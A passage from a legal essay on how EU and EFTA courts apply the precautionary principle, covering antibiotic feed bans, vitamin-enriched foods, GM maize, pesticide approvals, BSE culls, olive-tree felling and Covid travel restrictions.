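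The Council drew its reasons largely from SCAN's own analysis. SCAN had accepted that cross-resistance existed among streptogramins, that resistance genes in animals were a concern, and that dangerous hospital infections were becoming more common worldwide, but it had said that a full assessment must wait for better figures. The Council thought the existing information was enough for a precautionary measure. On this view, the Council and SCAN agreed about much of the evidence but differed about whether to act on it, a decision the test leaves to the political authority.

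The General Court was less convincing on SCAN's criticisms of the Danish evidence. SCAN thought other explanations fitted the *satA* findings better than a transfer from animals, and it doubted that the laboratory test reflected natural conditions. Each time, the court observed that SCAN had not excluded a transfer. This fairly answered Pfizer's complaint that the Council had distorted SCAN's opinion, because the Council had claimed only a potential risk. But scientists can seldom exclude anything completely. If "not excluded" were enough, the third step would rule out almost nothing, so the Council also needed evidence that pointed towards a transfer.

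The rat study was part of that evidence, but the Council had no proper expert opinion on it. According to Olivier Segnana's (2002) case note in the *German Law Journal*, the General Court held that SCAN's one-sentence dismissal of the study was not a scientific opinion, because SCAN had not followed its rules of procedure and had given no reasons, so the Council did not have to refute it. National officials had also discussed the study in the Standing Committee for Feedingstuffs, but the committee's work did not count as independent advice because it was a political body and did not publish its analysis.

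The General Court held that the institutions could do without an expert opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. It found such circumstances here because SCAN's earlier opinion, Denmark's data and Pfizer's comments had left the institutions "sufficiently well informed" to take the rat study into account themselves. That conclusion was generous to the institutions. Politicians and officials were free to decide that a small chance of losing an antibiotic was too much, but microbiologists should work out what gene transfer between nearly identical bacteria in rats implies for people.

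Pfizer also made a weaker argument, that both the Danish ban and the EU ban were unlawful because Denmark had not completed its scientific file until 1 April 1998, eleven weeks after the Danish ban began. The General Court replied that the Commission had to make its own assessment for the whole Community, so any defect in Denmark's assessment did not make the EU ban unlawful.

### Banning bacitracin zinc without an opinion on it

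SCAN had assessed virginiamycin but never bacitracin zinc. The Commission put Sweden's request on SCAN's agenda in February 1998, but SCAN declined to consider it, saying it was a matter for the Scientific Steering Committee, another EU advisory body. That committee set up a working group that was not due to report until mid-1999, after the Council's deadline.

The institutions therefore relied mainly on a report submitted by Sweden, even though it described the available information as "too scarce for an assessment of the possible risks" of bacitracin to human and animal health. Alpharma heard about the proposed ban from a trade association on 5 November 1998, six weeks before the Council adopted it. It wrote many letters and met Commission officials twice. The General Court held that the company had no right to a hearing, because the Council was adopting a general rule rather than a decision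 against one company.

Alpharma argued that the Commission could skip an expert opinion only in a genuine emergency, and nobody claimed there was one. The Commission said it could not force SCAN to answer in time. The General Court rejected this argument in *Alpharma* because the Commission could have set SCAN a deadline, and held that the institutions could not blame a failure to assess the risk on confusion among their own committees. It also rejected the Council's claim that the Standing Committee's discussions were scientific advice.

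The General Court still upheld the ban. In place of an opinion on bacitracin zinc, it accepted SCAN's work on the three other banned antibiotics and a series of reports by international and national bodies, including the World Health Organization and the Dutch Health Council. These reports recommended ending the use of growth promoters related to human medicines. The judges noted that large numbers of scientists had contributed to this work.

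The first kind of material was an odd choice, since SCAN had concluded that the evidence did not justify withdrawing any of the three antibiotics. The General Court used SCAN's analysis of how resistance develops and spreads, but not its conclusions, to support a ban on a fourth antibiotic that SCAN had not examined.

Most scientists thought growth promoters were most dangerous when doctors used the same or related drugs. Bacitracin zinc belonged to this group, so the Council could include it in the ban unless Alpharma showed that it was different. Alpharma tried to show this at each stage of the supposed path to harm.

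Alpharma said that the additive did not create resistance in animals because many of the bacteria were already naturally resistant. The Dutch Health Council thought that a 1985 study showed a clear increase in resistance, but the Swedish experts found the same study hard to evaluate. The General Court admitted that the evidence did not entirely support the EU Council's confident wording, but held that a divided scientific opinion was enough.

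There was almost no research on whether resistance to bacitracin zinc could reach people. A British government review had found no reported link between its use in animals and resistance in people. Alpharma said that the resistance genes lay on chromosomes, which do not move easily between bacteria, but it conceded in written answers that chromosomes are mobile to some extent. More damagingly, its own expert, Professor Olsvik, accepted at the hearing that a public authority without data on the product itself could draw conclusions from experiments on other antibiotics, although strictly as a scientist he wanted that data.

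Alpharma argued that resistance to bacitracin zinc would do people little harm, because it was a minor drug that could damage the kidneys if it entered the bloodstream. But about a hundred authorised medicines contained it, mostly for infections of areas like the skin, eyes and ears. One small study from 1995 suggested that it might also treat vancomycin-resistant infections, although later studies found little effect. The General Court allowed the Council to protect this possible future use as well as the existing ones, even though it was uncertain both whether the resistance would spread to people and whether the drug would ever work against vancomycin-resistant infections.

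### Was the General Court too lenient?

Segnana sees a certain "leniency" in how the General Court applied its own requirements. The judges insisted on independent, published expert advice but excused its absence twice, once for the rat study and once for bacitracin zinc. The circumstances seem to have counted as exceptional because the institutions already had enough other information, since the judges never identified anything exceptional about the timing or the danger. That comes close to requiring an expert opinion only when the institutions' other information is insufficient.

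Segnana still thinks the approach is right. He separates a formal side of precaution, the scientific assessment, from a substantial side, the political judgement about whether the risk is acceptable. Courts can review the scientific assessment fairly strictly, because they can check whether qualified and independent people examined the evidence and whether the authority gave reasons. They should be more reserved about the political judgement, because scientists should not decide which risks society will accept when the science is uncertain.

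This is a good defence of the Council's decision to overrule SCAN on virginiamycin. SCAN's advice that people could safely wait for better figures depended partly on how much it would matter if SCAN was wrong, and elected governments were entitled to judge that differently. It is a much weaker defence of the missing opinions. Whether resistance to bacitracin zinc can pass from chickens to people is a question of fact, and a democratic mandate does not help to answer it. Under Segnana's distinction, the missing opinions were a formal failing, and he expects the courts to be strict about those.

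The result in *Alpharma* is easier to defend than the way the institutions reached it. The company's expert, Olsvik, accepted the main inference, and there was wide agreement that antibiotics shared with human medicine were the most dangerous ones to put in feed. A regulator facing a group of similar products cannot always wait for tests on each one, particularly when the manufacturers have little reason to pay for them. But Olsvik conceded the point only in July 2001, more than two years after the ban began. If the Commission had made SCAN answer by a fixed date in 1998, the Council would have had an independent view on that inference before it acted.

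### What happened to growth promoters

Alpharma had also warned that without bacitracin zinc, more chickens would develop a serious gut disease, and vets would treat them with stronger antibiotics that mattered far more to human medicine. The General Court considered the experience of Sweden, where animal health suffered significantly in the first three years after the 1986 ban, but farmers then improved hygiene and total antibiotic use in farming fell. Alpharma pointed out that Sweden produced no more than 1.5% of the Community's output and kept its animals less densely than Denmark, the Netherlands or France. The judges accepted that the change would probably be harder in those countries. But they thought that ending constant low doses would at least partly offset any extra use of antibiotics as treatment, and the World Health Organization's experts had suggested that such low doses could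 be worse for resistance than short courses at full strength.

The EU later removed the four antibiotics that the Council had spared in 1998: avilamycin, flavophospholipol, monensin sodium and salinomycin sodium. Regulation (EC) No 1831/2003 banned the use of antibiotics as growth promoters from 1 January 2006, with an exception for additives that control certain parasites. The decision to spare avilamycin had been hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Alpharma*. The Dutch report on which the judges relied had recommended withdrawing avilamycin together with virginiamycin and bacitracin, because a related human drug was in development.

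Since January 2022, Regulation (EU) 2019/6 has also prohibited using antimicrobial medicines to make animals grow faster. The Council described the 1998 ban as an "interim protective measure" that it could reconsider after more research, but none of the four antibiotics has returned to European feed as a growth promoter.

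## How much evidence is enough, and who must supply it?

Under *Pfizer*, an authority needs scientific data showing that a risk is more than conjecture, but the General Court did not say how much more. The courts have worked that out case by case, in disputes over corn flakes, turkey feed, food supplements and cannabis oil. Many of these disputes concerned a national ban on a product already sold elsewhere in Europe. The government then had to justify its ban under the health exception to the free movement of goods, and the courts interpret that exception strictly.

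### Corn flakes with added iron

In the 1990s Norway let manufacturers add nutrients to food only if Norwegians needed them. In April 1997 Kellogg's applied to sell German-made corn flakes with 7 mg of iron per 100 grams and small amounts of three B vitamins. The food authority refused because the population did not need the extra nutrients. Kellogg's complained to the health ministry, which replied that the case did not depend on whether these corn flakes were harmless. The ministry said that if it approved them, it would have to treat every later applicant the same way, and people might end up taking in too much from an unknown number of enriched foods.

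Norway is outside the EU, but the European Economic Area Agreement applies most single-market rules there. The EFTA Court hears cases about how Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein follow those rules. It ruled against Norway on 5 April 2001 (EFTA Court, 2002).

The judges called the ministry's prediction "too hypothetical and conjectural". After approving one cereal, the authorities could still have refused a later product if Norwegians were by then eating too much enriched food. Norway was also inconsistent, since it allowed up to 10 mg of iron per 100 grams in brown whey cheese.

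Norway eventually produced evidence about iron. The body can excrete only a limited amount, so stores can build up, especially in healthy men and postmenopausal women. The government estimated that 20,000 Norwegians had two copies of the gene for haemochromatosis, a hereditary iron overload, and that more than 500,000 had one copy. But the government attached this research to a letter in January 2000, two and a half years after refusing the application, and did not apply it to the corn flakes. It carried out a comprehensive risk assessment only once the case was in court.

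That delay probably decided the case. The EFTA Court had to judge Norway's position on 14 January 2000, when the deadline for compliance expired. It added that, on the information available by the time of the judgment, nobody had shown a material breach, particularly as Norway was by then planning to stop adding iron to whey cheese. The court might well have upheld the same ban if the authorities had done the research before they decided.

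### Vitamins that the Danes and the Dutch did not need

Denmark had a similar rule and lost at the Court of Justice in *Commission v Denmark* (2003). It allowed added vitamins and minerals in only four situations, such as putting iodine in salt to prevent a widespread deficiency or replacing the vitamin C that fruit juice loses in processing. Denmark relied on *Sandoz* (1983), in which the Court had let the Netherlands restrict vitamins while the harmful dose was unknown. It inferred that where scientists could not set a safe limit, a government only had to show that nobody needed the vitamin. It also said that assessing every product separately was impossible in practice.

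The Court of Justice rejected that reading of *Sandoz*. Whether people need a nutrient can be relevant to how much more of it they can safely eat, but a food is not dangerous just because people don't need the added nutrient. Denmark had cited studies suggesting that vitamins A, D and B6 could be toxic even in relatively low doses. Those studies might have justified limits on those three vitamins, but Denmark had banned adding any vitamin or mineral.

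The Netherlands had a better case and still lost in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 2 December 2004* (2004), known as *Commission v Netherlands*. The Dutch restrictions covered only one form of vitamin A, vitamin D, folic acid, selenium, copper and zinc. For each of these, scientists had shown that harm becomes possible at a dose not much higher than the recommended daily allowance. The authorities refused to let Kellogg's sell cereals with vitamin D and folic acid, or let Inkosport sell energy bars with folic acid.

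The safety margin between the amount people needed and the harmful dose differed from one nutrient to another. Even where the margin was small, a food could supply more of a nutrient than people needed without taking them past the harmful dose. The Dutch government had no study showing that even slightly exceeding the recommended allowance was a real risk. It had also failed to consider what the new food would replace. Until December 1999, Dutch law required manufacturers to add vitamin D to fat spreads, so someone who ate enriched cereal instead of bread and margarine might consume no more vitamin D than before.

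The government also wanted to reserve some of the margin for products aimed at people with a nutrient deficiency. The Court of Justice answered that the government could still approve such products later, because these people would be further from the harmful dose. This answer is less convincing, since other shoppers could buy those products too.

The judges in all three cases accepted that an authority can consider a person's whole diet, including every source of a nutrient already on the market and any further source it can reasonably foresee. Norway's concern about a growing number of enriched foods was therefore legitimate, but Norway had not estimated how many would arrive or what people would consume. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which brought the case, pointed out that other countries had allowed some enriched foods without their markets being flooded.

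In *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2004), the Court of Justice ruled against France over enriched foods for which it had not established a real risk, but allowed it to keep energy drinks such as Red Bull off the market. France could cite expert concerns about specific ingredients in the drinks. French experts had warned about the caffeine, and the EU's Scientific Committee on Food had been unable to conclude that the high levels of taurine and glucuronolactone were safe.

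### Proving a risk that nobody understands

Two paragraphs of *Commission v Denmark* seem to contradict each other. In paragraph 48, the Court of Justice allows a ban only if a "real risk" appears "sufficiently established" on the latest scientific data. In paragraph 49, it lets a state act before anyone has fully demonstrated that the risk is real. The Court repeated both points the next year in *Greenham and Abel*, another case about food with added nutrients.

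The two paragraphs are compatible if the state must prove that its investigation was sound and gave reason for concern, but need not prove the danger itself. It must identify a possible harmful effect and use the best current research to assess how probable and serious that effect is. If the research is insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, the state may restrict the product, provided "the likelihood of real harm to public health persists should the risk materialise".

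That proviso is hard to interpret, because a risk that materialises is harmful by definition. It is most useful when read as requiring the suspected effect to be an injury, not just a measurable difference in a food or in someone's blood. The Court adapted the wording from the EFTA Court, which had written "considerable harm". "Real" sets a lower threshold, since a mild illness is real harm but may not be considerable.

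### Maize flour and turkey feed

In the 1990s companies could sell some foods derived from genetically modified plants after merely notifying the Commission, if an expert body had found them "substantially equivalent" to ordinary foods. Monsanto and other companies used this simplified procedure for maize flour after a British committee had found it equivalent. In 2000 an Italian scientific institute detected traces of protein from the inserted genes in the flour. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-236/01* (2003), the institute did not think the protein endangered health, but Italy's scientific bodies disagreed about the products. Italy suspended sales in August 2000.

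The companies challenged the suspension, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice for guidance. In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), the judges held that traces of protein did not by themselves prevent the flour from being equivalent to ordinary flour. A state could still suspend sales temporarily if it had evidence of a "specific risk", but general misgivings about genetic modification were not enough. The judges left the Italian court to apply this test, which was difficult for Italy to meet because the institute that had found the protein saw no danger in it.

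The Court let Italy meet its burden of proof with less evidence because its measure was only temporary and nobody had fully assessed the flour's safety under the simplified procedure. The Court was stricter in *Fidenato*, where the EU had authorised the maize for cultivation. As GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) recounts, a member state could not then take emergency measures on the precautionary principle alone.

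The Council had stronger evidence in *Solvay Pharmaceuticals v Council*, which the Court of First Instance decided in October 2003. Nifursol was a feed additive that turkey farmers used to prevent blackhead, an often fatal parasitic disease. It is a nitrofuran, and the EU had already banned other nitrofurans in animals raised for food because scientists could not establish a safe level of residues. The EU's feed committee found that the data on nifursol did not rule out genetic damage or cancer, so it could not set an acceptable daily intake for people who ate the meat.

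The Council withdrew the authorisation of nifursol in 2002, and the court upheld the withdrawal, although nobody had shown that eating turkey treated with it made anyone ill. There was a recognised way in which nifursol might cause illness, and experts had not found enough evidence of safety in the company's own studies.

### Amino acids and cannabidiol

Germany prohibited amino acids in food unless the manufacturer obtained a derogation. Queisser Pharma applied for one in 2006 to use L-histidine in a supplement, while arguing that a harmless ingredient needed no permission. The authorities refused in 2012. A derogation lasted at most three years and could be renewed only three times, according to NutraIngredients' *ECJ strikes down German amino acid restrictions* (2017). EU Law Radar reports that the company objected to permission being temporary even for a harmless ingredient.

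The Court of Justice ruled on 19 January 2017 that Germany could not impose those time limits where a manufacturer had established that a substance was safe. It also held that the general prohibition breached Articles 6 and 7 of the General Food Law if Germany had analysed the risks of only some amino acids. The headline in NutraIngredients slightly overstates the ruling, because the Court left it to the administrative court in Brunswick to decide what Germany's analysis had covered.

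The cannabidiol case, C-663/18, began when France prosecuted two directors of a French company for selling Kanavape, an electronic cigarette with oil containing cannabidiol (CBD), a substance in the cannabis plant that does not make people high. A Czech producer had lawfully extracted the CBD from whole hemp plants, but French law allowed businesses to use only the fibre and seeds. A Marseille court gave both men suspended prison sentences, and the appeal court asked whether the French rule was compatible with EU law.

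In November 2020 the Court of Justice answered that, according to the available scientific data, CBD did not appear to be psychoactive or harmful. France did not have to show that CBD was as dangerous as a narcotic, but it could maintain the ban only if the appeal court found a real rather than hypothetical risk. The Court also noted that France did not seem to ban synthetic CBD, which has the same properties and would therefore pose any health risk that plant-derived CBD did.

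### What separates the measures that stood from those that fell

| Case | Product | Evidence | Missing proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kellogg's* (2001) | Corn flakes with iron and B vitamins | Iron can build up in the body | A risk assessment before the refusal | Ban unlawful |
| *Commission v Denmark* (2003) | Foods with any added vitamin or mineral | Some vitamins may be toxic in low doses | An assessment of each nutrient | Ban unlawful |
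| *Commission v Netherlands* (2004) | Foods with any of six nutrients | Safety margins are narrow | Harm at any intake above the recommended amount | Ban unlawful |
| *Monsanto* (2003) | Flour from modified maize | Traces of new protein; divided experts | A specific risk from the protein | Left to the Italian court |
| *Solvay* (2003) | Nifursol in turkey feed | Unresolved concerns about genetic damage and cancer | Proof that residues harm people | Withdrawal upheld |
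| *Queisser* (2017) | Supplements with amino acids | An analysis that may have covered only some amino acids | An analysis of the others | Time limits unlawful; the rest left to the German court |
| Cannabidiol (2020) | CBD from whole hemp plants | Concern about possible effects | Evidence that CBD itself is harmful | Ban unlawful unless the French court finds a real risk |

An authority's case is strongest when it can describe how the product might injure someone. The Council did this for nifursol, as it had for virginiamycin in *Pfizer*. Italy pointed to an unfamiliar protein but did not explain what harm it would do.

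The evidence should also concern the product that the authority wants to restrict, though the courts have been flexible about this. In *Alpharma* the Council could rely on evidence about other antibiotics to restrict bacitracin zinc. It had grouped the antibiotics by the feature that made them dangerous. Germany had a weaker case for extending its findings about certain amino acids to all of them, because amino acids share a chemical structure but are not necessarily harmful at similar doses or in similar ways.

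The Court of Justice looks at the latest data available when the authority decides, so Norway could not use later research to justify its refusal. The authority must also have reason to think that people would suffer real harm if its suspicion were correct. Iron overload meets this condition, but an unneeded vitamin may not, because it may pass through the body.

The cases differ in who adopted the measure as well as in the quality of the evidence. EU institutions adopted the measures that survived in *Solvay*, *Pfizer* and *Alpharma*, while national governments adopted every measure in the table that failed. A government that blocks trade has to justify an exception to the Treaty, whereas an EU institution usually loses only if it made a manifest error. Some of the national bans might have fared better as EU measures. Still, France won on energy drinks, and the Commission has lost a case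 over appetite suppressants.

### Who has to prove what

When a product needs approval before sale, as medicines and pesticides do, the manufacturer must supply the safety studies. If the studies leave serious doubt, the authority can refuse approval, so the uncertainty counts against the manufacturer.

Under EU pesticide rules, the company that wants to sell a product supplies its safety tests. Activists objected to this after French prosecutors charged them with damaging containers of the weedkiller glyphosate, and the criminal court in Foix asked the Court of Justice whether the rules were precautionary enough. The Court upheld the rules in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019), and Paulini analyses its reasoning in *Fact or Fiction*. The judges considered it natural that a company which must prove safety should also provide the tests. The authorities must check those tests independently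 and take other reliable research into account.

For goods that need no approval, uncertainty favours the seller until the authority produces grounds for doubting their safety. Of two products with equally patchy safety records, one could stay off the market because it needs approval while the other remains on sale.

A government that requires permits still bears the burden of proof. In *Commission v Denmark* the Court of Justice accepted that states may require permission for foods with added nutrients. But if a product was already lawfully on sale in another member state, the authorities had to show a real risk before refusing permission. In the Dutch case, traders tried to prove that people needed their products, but the judges said this did not shift the burden of proof to them.

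### Withdrawing an approval

An approved product raises a harder problem. Its maker has persuaded the authority that it is safe, but scientists may later find something the original studies missed. The leading case is *Artegodan*, which the Court of First Instance decided in November 2002.

In 1996 the Commission reviewed amphetamine-related appetite suppressants sold by several companies and let them stay on the market with common warnings and conditions. In 2000 it ordered member states to withdraw them. The known risks had changed little, but the experts' view of the benefits had changed. New clinical guidelines called for evidence of lasting weight loss, while doctors prescribed these drugs only for short periods. The Commission's expert committee therefore concluded that the drugs were no longer worth the risk.

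The court put the burden of proof on the authority, which had to offer "solid and convincing evidence". That evidence had only to raise reasonable doubts about the drug's safety or effectiveness, not resolve the scientific uncertainty. The Commission still failed. The judges held that experts could not justify a withdrawal merely by applying a stricter criterion to the same facts, and needed new data or information to support the change.

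This protects companies from losing a product whenever professional opinion shifts, but it can also make an early mistake hard to correct. If the first committee misread a study, patients taking the drug face the same danger whether a new experiment reveals the mistake or a better committee finds it by rereading the study more carefully. The judges' approach is easier to accept for appetite suppressants, because the Commission had examined them only a few years earlier and the dispute was mainly about how much benefit to demand.

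The rule also has limited authority, because the Court of Justice did not rule on the need for new data when the Commission appealed. In July 2003 it upheld the annulment of the withdrawals solely on the lower court's separate ground that the Commission lacked the power to order them.

Earlier that year, the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-3/00* (2003) had let a government take a stricter view of existing science. Denmark wanted to keep limits on nitrites and nitrates in food that were stricter than the EU's. The judges held that a state could justify keeping such rules by assessing the risk differently from the EU legislature, and that it did not necessarily need new evidence. However, Denmark was preserving an existing restriction, whereas the Commission in *Artegodan* was withdrawing permission that companies had relied on.

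### Reopening the file on bee-killing insecticides

Bayer and Syngenta challenged restrictions on three neonicotinoids, insecticides chemically related to nicotine. Farmers often buy seed already coated with them. The growing plant carries the insecticide into its leaves, pollen and nectar, where bees can encounter it. Dust from the coated seeds can also reach bees during sowing.

After the EU approved the three substances, several countries reported mass bee deaths. In 2012 researchers published new studies of harm to foraging bees and their colonies. The Commission consulted the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which in January 2013 identified high risks to bees from some uses and gaps in the data for others. That May the Commission banned many uses on crops that attract bees.

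Under the pesticide regulation, the Commission can review an approval in light of new scientific and technical knowledge. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court distinguished between starting a review and restricting the product. To start a review, the Commission needed only a new study that raised concerns beyond those earlier assessors knew about. It did not have to verify those concerns first, because the review was meant to do that.

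To restrict the product, the Commission had to show that it no longer met the approval criteria. The General Court applied the *Artegodan* standard, so solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts was enough. The Commission could also show that a change in the law had undermined the original approval. The EU had tightened its protection of bees since the first assessments, so a substance that had passed the old test might fail the new one on the same facts. *Artegodan* therefore limits experts who change their own criteria more than it limits legislators who change the legal ones.

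The Commission had also restricted spraying on leaves, although EFSA had assessed only treated seeds and granules. The Commission reasoned that the insecticide would spread through the plant in much the same way. The General Court accepted this, and the Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in May 2021. As with the antibiotics in *Alpharma*, the authority could fill a gap in the evidence by showing that the same mechanism was at work. But good evidence of danger did not excuse every other failing. On the day it ruled against Bayer, the General Court annulled restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment.

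The burden of proof thus depends partly on how carefully someone has already examined the product. Italy could act on fairly limited evidence because the maize flour had been through only a simplified procedure. The Commission needed new knowledge to reopen a pesticide approval granted after a full assessment. But once it had raised serious doubts, missing safety data counted against the manufacturer, much as in a first application. Missing data also counted against Solvay, which lost its authorisation for nifursol.

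### Do the courts ask for a percentage?

The judges did not require a numerical probability of harm in any of these cases. *Commission v Denmark* comes closest, because the Court of Justice said that a risk assessment must appraise "the degree of probability" of harmful effects as well as their seriousness, but it did not require a figure or say what figure would be high enough. The Council also never put a number on the "critical probability threshold" in *Alpharma*.

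Requiring authorities to state a risk as a percentage would defeat much of the precautionary principle's purpose. Scientists can calculate the chance of a known side effect from patient records, but they may have no meaningful way to estimate how likely a resistance gene is to pass from a turkey to a hospital patient. An authority that had to provide a figure would either wait for years or make one up.

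The disadvantage is that companies and governments cannot easily predict how much evidence will be enough. Garnett and Parsons describe a range between the minimum evidence needed to invoke precaution and the point at which scientists know enough for an ordinary risk assessment, and they find both limits unclear. The courts have not said, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe justifies a ban that a one-in-a-million chance of a rash would not. They let authorities consider severity, which suggests that it might, but they have never set out a formula. The EFTA Court left room for a zero-risk policy "in the most exceptional circumstances", without saying what those would be.

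Numbers can still help an authority where measurement is possible. The Dutch government could have estimated how much vitamin D people already consumed, how much enriched cereal would add after replacing other foods, and whether the total would exceed the harmful dose. It did not need to calculate how many people would fall ill from the cereal.

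## How severe may a precautionary measure be, and how long may it last?

Once an authority has enough evidence to act, proportionality limits what it may do. As in the BSE cases, the measure must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. Uncertainty makes this test easier for the authority to pass. If nobody knows exactly how a disease spreads, the authority does not have to prove that its measure will stop the disease, and the people affected can rarely prove that a milder one would work as well.

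### Slaughtering cattle that seemed healthy

In January 2002 a test found BSE in a slaughtered animal from a farm in north-eastern Germany. EU law then required the authorities to kill the animal's cohort, meaning cattle born in the same herd within a year of it, or reared with it during its first year, that might have eaten the same feed. The district ordered the slaughter of 50 such cattle and two of the infected animal's offspring. The German courts refused to suspend the order, and the animals were slaughtered on 4 April. The owner, Agrarproduktion Staebelow, continued its legal challenge because it feared another such order, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether the rule was proportionate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 12 January 2006* (2006), known as *Staebelow*, upheld the rule.

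The company argued that the culls were not suitable because they found hardly any infected animals. In 2001, German tests had found BSE in 38 of 2,593,260 healthy slaughtered cattle and in four of 8,952 killed in BSE culls, a rate about 30 times higher. The company's expert saw no significant difference, but at the ordinary rate one would expect about 0.13 infected animals among 8,952, so chance is unlikely to explain the four that were found.

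Still, culls under the rule killed 12,261 cattle between 2001 and October 2003, and tests found BSE in eight of them. More of them may have been infected, because the tests could not detect the disease early in its incubation.

The Court also held that, where legislators cannot accurately foresee a rule's effects, judges ask only whether the legislators' assessment was manifestly incorrect on the information they had at the time. Most of the company's statistics dated from after the rule was adopted. The Court found it sufficient that scientists had recommended reducing exposure to infected material and that the cull did so.

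Staebelow argued that killing the cohort was unnecessary because slaughterhouses already tested cattle and removed the most dangerous tissues. The Court answered that the tests missed early infections and that removing tissue protected people only if slaughterhouses did it properly. The EU's scientific committee had confirmed in January 2002 that killing the cohort reduced the risk further than these measures did. A milder measure makes a harsher one unnecessary only if it protects equally well, and neither testing nor tissue removal did.

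But the necessity requirement had already influenced the rule. The original regulation required authorities to kill the whole herd. The scientists advised that killing only the cohort would have largely the same effect, and the Commission made the wider cull optional before the regulation took effect.

The remaining question was whether the cull was excessive. The Court of Justice of the European Union checks whether the legislature took account of all the interests involved, including property and animal welfare. It noted that the regulation gave owners prompt compensation. Compensation does not address animal welfare, but it spreads the cost of acting on an uncertain risk across the public instead of leaving it with one farmer.

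### Felling olive trees without symptoms

*Xylella fastidiosa* is a bacterium that insects carry from plant to plant. Inspectors found it in 2013 in Puglia, in southern Italy, where olive trees were drying out and dying. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/789* (2015) ordered member states to remove all host plants within 100 metres of an infected plant, including those that looked healthy. The European Commission limited some of its measures to species susceptible to the European strains of the bacterium "in order to ensure proportionality", although research to identify those species was unfinished.

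Owners of healthy trees went to court. An administrative court in Rome suspended the order to remove neighbouring trees and asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid. According to The Local's *EU can now order Italy to cull thousands of 'sick' olive trees* (2016), Italian prosecutors had also halted the felling because nobody had proved that the bacterium was killing the trees.

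The Court upheld the decision in *Pesce*, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Commission peut obliger les États membres à enlever tous les végétaux* (2016) gives the precautionary principle as a justification for it. Granitto reported in *Olive Oil Times* that scientists had not established with certainty that the bacterium *Xylella* caused the trees' decline, but had found a significant correlation. The Court therefore accepted that felling was suitable.

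Agence Europe's *Court validates Commission measures for tackling Xylella fastidiosa* links the 100-metre distance to the insects' limited flight range. Felling only visibly sick trees would have been milder, but an infected tree can look healthy for months while insects feed on it and spread the bacterium. The Commission could explain why it had included healthy trees and why it had stopped at 100 metres. This was a better justification of necessity than the one the Court had accepted for gelatin in the BSE case.

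The decision did not provide for compensation. The Court held that this omission did not make it invalid, because owners might still claim compensation on the basis of their right to property. Compensation cannot replace a centuries-old tree, however, and the decision was less generous to owners than the BSE regulation.

The usual defence that a precautionary measure is only provisional is also weaker for slaughter and felling, because a later review can change the rule but cannot bring back a herd or an olive grove. Neither judgment set a higher standard of evidence for irreversible measures. This is hard to reconcile with *Pfizer*, where the General Court let the Council act early partly because antibiotic resistance might be irreversible. If the risk of irreversible harm from a product can justify acting on weaker evidence, a measure that itself does irreversible harm should require stronger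 evidence, or at least a closer look at the alternatives.

### Stopping people from travelling

The Court has applied similar reasoning to restrictions on people's movement. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Belgium banned non-essential travel to and from countries it classified as red zones, and required travellers arriving from them to take a test and quarantine. It classified Sweden as red on 12 July 2020. Nordic Info, a travel agency specialising in Scandinavia, cancelled all its summer trips to Sweden and helped customers already there return. Three days later Belgium moved Sweden from red to orange, according to the case note *The Legality of Covid-19 Travel Restrictions in an Area without Internal Frontiers*. The agency sued the Belgian state for its losses.

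In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that EU law allowed such a ban. A member state facing uncertainty about a danger to health could rely on the precautionary principle and did not have to assess each traveller individually. But it had to give reasons for its rules, which had to be clear, precise, non-discriminatory, proportionate and open to challenge. The Court of Justice left the Brussels court to apply those conditions to the Belgian rules.

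In *EU Court of Justice on Travel Bans and Border Controls*, Dąbrowska-Kłosińska criticises the judgment as deferential and objects to a precautionary approach to limiting fundamental rights. The objection has some force, because a company that sells a feed additive can try to show that its product is safe, while a healthy person who wants to visit a friend has no comparable way to gain an exemption from a general travel ban. But Belgium was dealing with a virus that people carried without knowing it, when there was no vaccine. The ban also allowed essential journeys, which made it easier to defend than a complete closure.

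Nordic Info's losses show that a short measure can still be severe. Belgium reversed its decision within three days, but by then the travel agency had cancelled its summer season.

### Limits instead of bans

An authority can also restrict a product without banning it when the evidence of harm is incomplete. *Afton Chemical* (2010) concerned MMT, a manganese compound that refiners add to petrol to raise its octane rating. The European Parliament and the Council suspected that it harmed health and the environment. They capped manganese in fuel at 6 milligrams per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, and required labels on fuel that contained it. Afton, which made MMT, said the evidence did not justify the limits. The Court of Justice upheld them because the studies left real uncertainty about the harm, and it did not find the producers' losses disproportionate to the protection of health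 and the environment.

In *Gowan* (2010), the Commission had approved the fungicide fenarimol for eighteen months instead of the usual maximum of ten years, and only for certain crops. Studies suggested that it might disrupt hormones, and international experts were still developing tests for such effects. The Court ruled that this concern was more than hypothetical and upheld both restrictions.

Time-limited approvals are easier to justify as necessary, since the authority has already chosen not to impose a harsher measure. But eighteen months leaves a company little time to run long-term studies, and even less if nobody has settled which studies would count. If the approval expires before the studies are finished, it can have the same effect as a ban, only later.

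### The fipronil case

An authority that identifies a plausible danger still faces limits on what it can do, although the cases so far might suggest it faces almost none. The main example is *BASF Agro* (2018), which the Commission lost because it failed to do some fairly simple preparation, not because its measure was too harsh.

Fipronil is an insecticide that farmers use on seeds, among other things. After Italy sent new information about bees and coated maize seeds, the European Commission reviewed fipronil's approval and asked EFSA to assess the risk. In August 2013 the Commission restricted fipronil to greenhouse crops and the seeds of a few vegetables, such as leeks, onions and cabbages, that farmers harvest before they flower. It also told member states to change or withdraw existing authorisations. BASF asked the General Court to annul the restrictions.

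The General Court of the European Union annulled most of the restrictions on fipronil on 17 May 2018. According to the court's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the Commission had not compared the consequences of acting with the possible consequences of doing nothing for the various interests at stake. The Commission's own Communication requires this comparison, and the judges treated its absence as a breach of the precautionary principle itself, without saying that fipronil was safe for bees.

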